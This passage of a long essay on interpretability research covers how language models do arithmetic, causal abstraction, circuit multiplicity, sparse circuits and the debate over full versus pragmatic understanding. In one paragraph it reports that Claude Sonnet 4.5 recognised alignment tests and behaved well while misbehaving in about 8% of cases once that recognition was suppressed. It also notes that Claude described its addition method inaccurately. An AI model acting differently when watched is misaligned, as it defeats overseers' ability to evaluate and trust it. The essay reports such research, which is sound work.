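Those models all answer in a single token. Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, writes one digit per token from left to right, so it must choose the first digits before writing the later ones. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how it adds three ten-digit numbers.

In a shorter sum, 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5, and the rest of the numbers, 23 + 92 + 36, add up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds. The model should round 1.51 down to a carry of 1 and write 6 as the hundreds digit. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates this quantity with some random error and then rounds down. Their best fit puts the typical error at 0.05, which is too small to change the carry at 1.51. But if the last number is 184, the quantity is 1.99, and an error of that size would push the estimate past 2 about 42% of the time, so the model would write 7 instead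 of 6.

The measured errors follow this pattern, peaking where the quantity is near a whole number. Wen and colleagues also shifted the model's internal activity toward a larger or smaller carry. The digit changed as predicted, and a smaller shift was enough when the quantity was already close to the threshold.

The noise may not explain all the mistakes. For random numbers, an error of 0.05 should make about 4% of carries wrong, but the model got 13.7% of digits wrong in a later test. That test may have used harder sums, or the model may also make other kinds of errors.

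In the same test, Wen and colleagues decoded the column sum and the carry from the model's activity and overruled its answer when it didn't match them. This corrected 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the right ones alone, raising accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. The information needed for the right digit was therefore present in many of the failures, though the test doesn't show that it was present in most. The carry was evidently the weak point, since in another version of the test, supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

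These errors look more like the result of a sound method applied to an imprecise quantity than the result of a missing heuristic. They also differ from GPT-J's errors, which didn't depend on carrying. This difference may come from how the two models write numbers, since GPT-J computes the whole answer at once.

### One pass and written steps

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the features they traced showed that it had used the two parallel paths. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

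A model can still add by the schoolbook method if it writes the steps out, because each written digit becomes an input to later passes. If it works from right to left, like the small transformers that wrote their sums backwards, each step is one of only 200 cases (two digits and a carry of 0 or 1). A model that gets all 200 right and always picks out the correct digits can add numbers of any length that fits in its input, whether it handles each case by a formula, a memorised table or a bag of heuristics.

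Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee a right answer, because mistakes accumulate. If each step has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, a 20-digit sum comes out right 98% of the time and a 1,000-digit sum only 37%. Running code removes most of this risk, because the model only has to copy the two numbers correctly into a line of Python and the computer does the addition exactly.

The strongest models of late 2026 produce mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. A model can make many wrong attempts before it finds a valid proof, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. A model that uses heuristics within a single pass can therefore still reach exact results.

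## What this means for explaining real models

A researcher who finds the exact rule a network computes can predict every answer the network will give. If the network only approximates the rule, the rule predicts most of its answers but none of its mistakes, so the researcher needs to describe what the network itself computes and have a way to check that description.

### When a network "implements" an algorithm

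The most developed standard for whether a network implements an algorithm is *causal abstraction*. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate quantities and says where in the network each one is represented. The network implements the algorithm if changing any of these quantities in the network always has the same effect as changing it in the algorithm.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this standard to GPT-2-small after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The trained network got all 1,000 sums right. One hypothesis was that it adds the first two numbers and then the third. To test this, one can run the network on 2 + 3 + 4 and on 5 + 1 + 7. If part of its activity holds the sum of the first two numbers, copying that part from the second run into the first should replace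 5 with 6 and change the answer from 9 to 10. This swap is an *interchange intervention*, and a hypothesis's score is the percentage of swaps that produce the answer it predicts.

Nobody knew where the network might hold such a sum, so Pîslar and colleagues used a training procedure to find the directions in each layer's activity that made the swaps work best. Up to layer 4 of 12, the network still held the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it held only their total. In between, each hypothesis about a partial sum was right for only some swaps. The hypothesis that the layer holds whatever determines the total scored 100% at every layer, but it doesn't explain how the network adds.

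Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a score of 70% would mean the algorithm is mostly right or completely misleading. The answer depends partly on how often a wrong hypothesis would succeed by luck, which might be half the time with yes-or-no outputs. In that case, a hypothesis that is right on 40% of swaps and lucky on half of the rest would score 70%. The same score would be better evidence if the answer could be any number from 3 to 30, because lucky matches would be rarer.

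### Different algorithms for different inputs

An early study, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), handled partial matches by looking for the largest set of inputs on which every swap worked. Pîslar and colleagues found this too rigid, because a single failed swap counts as total failure. They instead let different algorithms cover different inputs. For example, a network adding x, y and z might start with x + y when x is small and with y + z when x is larger. Their procedure assigns inputs to algorithms while the score stays above a chosen minimum, and leaves the rest unexplained. Covering more inputs makes a hypothesis stronger but usually lowers its score.

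They also trained the network to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. The network could work from the inside out or first rewrite the expression as "X or not Y". When they required a perfect score, no single hypothesis covered more than about half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they lowered the requirement to 80%, every hypothesis covered every input, so a score of 80% on this task doesn't distinguish between the rival hypotheses.

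Combining algorithms suits networks that have learned different partial rules for different inputs. But the procedure chooses the inputs for each algorithm by checking which swaps succeeded, so a combination should cover more inputs than any one of its algorithms. The result is a list of inputs, which doesn't show which algorithm the network would use on a new one. The Collatz networks had a better explanation. Their partial rules also covered separate groups of inputs, but a number's binary ending determined its group, so the explanation extended to untested numbers.

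### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Even a perfect score may not identify a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could examine every possible *circuit*, meaning a part of the network that might do the task alone. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and they could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also looked for places where the network carried out either of two candidate algorithms, and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

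A single neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose it adds its two inputs, giving 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). The neuron computes OR if a researcher treats any value above 0.5 as "on", and AND if the threshold is 1.5. Since the neuron actually outputs the number of inputs that are 1, some of the 536 interpretations probably exist only because the method requires every neuron to be a yes-or-no gate, though this doesn't explain why so many different circuits worked.

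As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when one network had to learn several logic gates at once, which suggests that harder tasks allow fewer explanations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

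They question whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An explanation of a network may likewise be good enough if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. This position is reasonable for a network that is always right, but XOR has only four basic inputs, so there are few cases where competing explanations could make different predictions. A network that makes mistakes provides another test, because explanations that all predict its correct answers may make different predictions about where it fails.

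The choice between explanations can matter in practice. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which builds on work by Méloux and colleagues, finds that different defensible choices of method lead to circuits that are not functionally interchangeable. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) examines the kind of tool that Anthropic used to trace 36 + 59 through Claude. In a toy model with a known mechanism, the tool could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers. Anthropic's researchers had checked their trace by changing the original model's activity, which protects against this error better than checking that the answers match.

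### Simplified copies that fail on new inputs

Researchers often explain a network by studying a simplified copy of it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed that such a copy can match the network on familiar inputs but differ from it on unfamiliar ones. They trained small transformers on strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and tested whether the networks could predict the right closing bracket.

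In one copy of the network, Friedman and colleagues reduced the information that attention uses in the second layer to a few dimensions. With only four, the copy made nearly the same predictions as the network on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the network was still almost perfect, but the copy often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the copy would have underestimated how much of the rule the network had learned. They suggest that the copy kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer details that the network needed for new patterns.

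Another copy could attend only to the position with the highest attention score. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the network scored about 75% and this copy scored slightly higher, so the copy made the network look closer to the rule than it was.

Similar gaps appeared in transformers trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps were largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original network to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java code showed no such gap. The study used small networks and simplified only one part at a time, but more recent work on circuits has found the same problem.

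### A circuit that averages instead of counting

An explanation can also reveal failures that ordinary tests miss. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest networks, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or *dense*, network with the same overall loss.

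One task was to decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. The network's circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold, whereas a programmer would count the brackets that are still open.

In a made-up example, each opening bracket scores 1, every other token scores 0, and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the circuit distinguishes them. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, below the threshold, so the circuit classifies it as flat.

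Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long nested lists would fool the full network. The long lists also fooled dense networks of similar ability. The researchers could cause the opposite error by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list. Someone who explained the network by saying it counts brackets would have been right about most short lists but would not have foreseen either failure.

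Sparse networks are easier to interpret, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, and researchers took about a day to interpret each of three circuits by hand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet". A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that researchers can describe the roles of many of the remaining weights individually, which is not true of dense networks.

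Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits but found that the search for them can go wrong. One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the first name. Drori ran the search only on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so choosing the opposite of the second name's gender also gave the right answer. When both names had the same gender, the full network was still right 81% of the time, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Yet many of the extracted circuits followed the second-name rule. The search learns from examples, so like a network, it can learn the wrong rule when more than one rule fits them.

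Drori also extracted a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, although the network had no reason to learn the task. Drori set the activity of the rest of the network to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had set it to its average. Drori thinks using the average may give more faithful circuits. The results are a warning about the search method, but they don't show that training sparse networks is a mistake. The bracket circuit has better support than most because Gao and colleagues tested its predictions on the full network.

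### Deducing a network's accuracy

Under ARC's standard, an explanation must let someone estimate a network's accuracy from the weights, so it has to account for the network's mistakes. The explanation "It finds the second-largest number" implies an accuracy of 100%, so it can't fully explain a network that scores 95.3%.

One way to judge such an estimate is to compare it with random testing that uses the same amount of computation. ARC's ten-weight network, which picks the smaller of two numbers, is wrong on about 1 pair in 13,000. Measuring that rate to within about 10% means finding roughly 100 errors, which takes about 1.3 million random pairs. ARC deduced the error rate with a handful of calculations on the weights. Because a single estimate can be right by luck, ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights and checking the method on many altered networks.

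ARC's stricter test counts how surprising the facts in the explanation are. A check that could equally well have gone either way costs one bit. For the ten-weight network, the count is:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of ten weights, and whether four of them were larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of two coefficients was larger in four wedges of the plane | 4 |
| That the coefficients matched to 1 part in 2,048 in the other two wedges | 22 |
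| Total | 40 |

ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no greater than the bits of selection that training used to reach its weights. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that standard. The wedge-by-wedge method would fail for a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the checks would soon require more bits than the weights contain.

The standard is hard to meet, and ARC would regard an estimate that merely matched random testing on its 432-weight network as a major breakthrough. A correct estimate doesn't have to identify the inputs on which a network fails, although the analysis of the ten-weight network does. It also doesn't have to make sense to a person, and ARC says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach. The approach would be most useful for failures too rare to find by testing, such as a failure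 on one in a billion inputs, which a million random tests would probably miss.

### Learning about the world from a network

*Microscope AI* is the hope of learning about a subject by studying a network. Casper doubts this hope, and that doubt is partly supported by the fact that nobody found the formula in the weights of Casper's transformer.

A table of cut-offs can still help someone find a formula. Under Casper's rule, the label changes at about y = 20.5 in row 30 and at about y = 64.5 in row 40. The second cut-off is 3.15 times the first, and (40/30)⁴ is 3.16. A researcher with several such cut-offs could guess that they grow as the fourth power of x, which is correct for this curve. But the researcher would have to make that guess, and could have made it from the training labels without the network. A network might be more useful where the data are noisy or have large gaps. Even then,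 it may have learned something other than the underlying law, as the orbit networks did when they fitted ellipses instead of computing forces.

Some proponents of the program synthesis hypothesis argue that a network may contain a program that researchers don't know how to see. They point to a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor that ran arcade games. Disabling individual transistors revealed little about how the chip worked, even though it was running programs. The same transistor can help keep score, draw the picture and play sounds, so the chip looks disorganised to anyone who studies it one transistor at a time.

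This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a network's messy interior that it contains no program. It also makes the hypothesis hard to test by inspecting the network, because failing to find a program no longer counts against it. The network's wrong answers are more useful evidence. Casper's transformer makes about 180 mistakes, so it can't be carrying out Casper's formula exactly, however its neurons are organised. It could still be running a different program, such as Goldstein's row scheme.

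### Full understanding or useful tools

Researchers also disagree about how much of a network they need to understand. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. One reason was its experience with *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite a network's activity as a small number of more readable features. The rewrite never quite matches the original, and the team could not say how small the error would have to be or what a smaller error would show. The team now judges methods by whether they help with a specific task.

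Its main example was a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests, partly because it often recognised them as tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signal for this recognition, misbehaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. Their partial understanding of the model was enough to show that the original result was misleading.

A few days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), arguing that a method which works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, especially on future models that differ from today's. Gao concedes that the strictest tests researchers can think of give every existing method "a score of precisely zero", but sees this as a way to measure progress. One commenter replied that no person could keep track of all the detail in a large model,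 or rule out that an overlooked part would overturn an explanation. Another asked whether each region of the data might have a valid explanation even if the whole has none. The middle layers of the three-number adder suggest that this could happen.

Anthropic has since moved in the pragmatic direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks' mechanisms, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Anthropic also needs to investigate the causes of misbehaviour that has already occurred.

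The ambitious goal would be easier to reach if large models mostly contained exact rules, because a short description could then cover every input. A full description of a patchwork would be long, and each piece would have its own exceptions. The studies of single-pass arithmetic suggest that models contain patchworks, though these studies cover only a small part of what language models do. Pragmatic tools also have trouble with exceptions, since a tool that works on the tested inputs can fail on others. Google DeepMind expected classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features to work better on new kinds of data, but they mostly did not.

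Both camps can use the test that Gao and colleagues applied to the bracket circuit. A researcher uses the explanation to construct an input that should make the network fail, then runs the network on it. Google DeepMind recommends hand-made examples of this kind, and Casper lists predictions about unusual inputs as one way to evaluate interpretability tools. An explanation that includes only the intended rule can't pass this test, because it predicts no failures.

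A high overall agreement score can hide this weakness, as it did with the simplified versions of Casper's transformer. Researchers who know the labelling function should therefore report agreement on the network's mistakes separately. For real models they often don't know the function, but they can still test inputs on which two plausible rules disagree, as Drori did with sentences about two people of the same gender.
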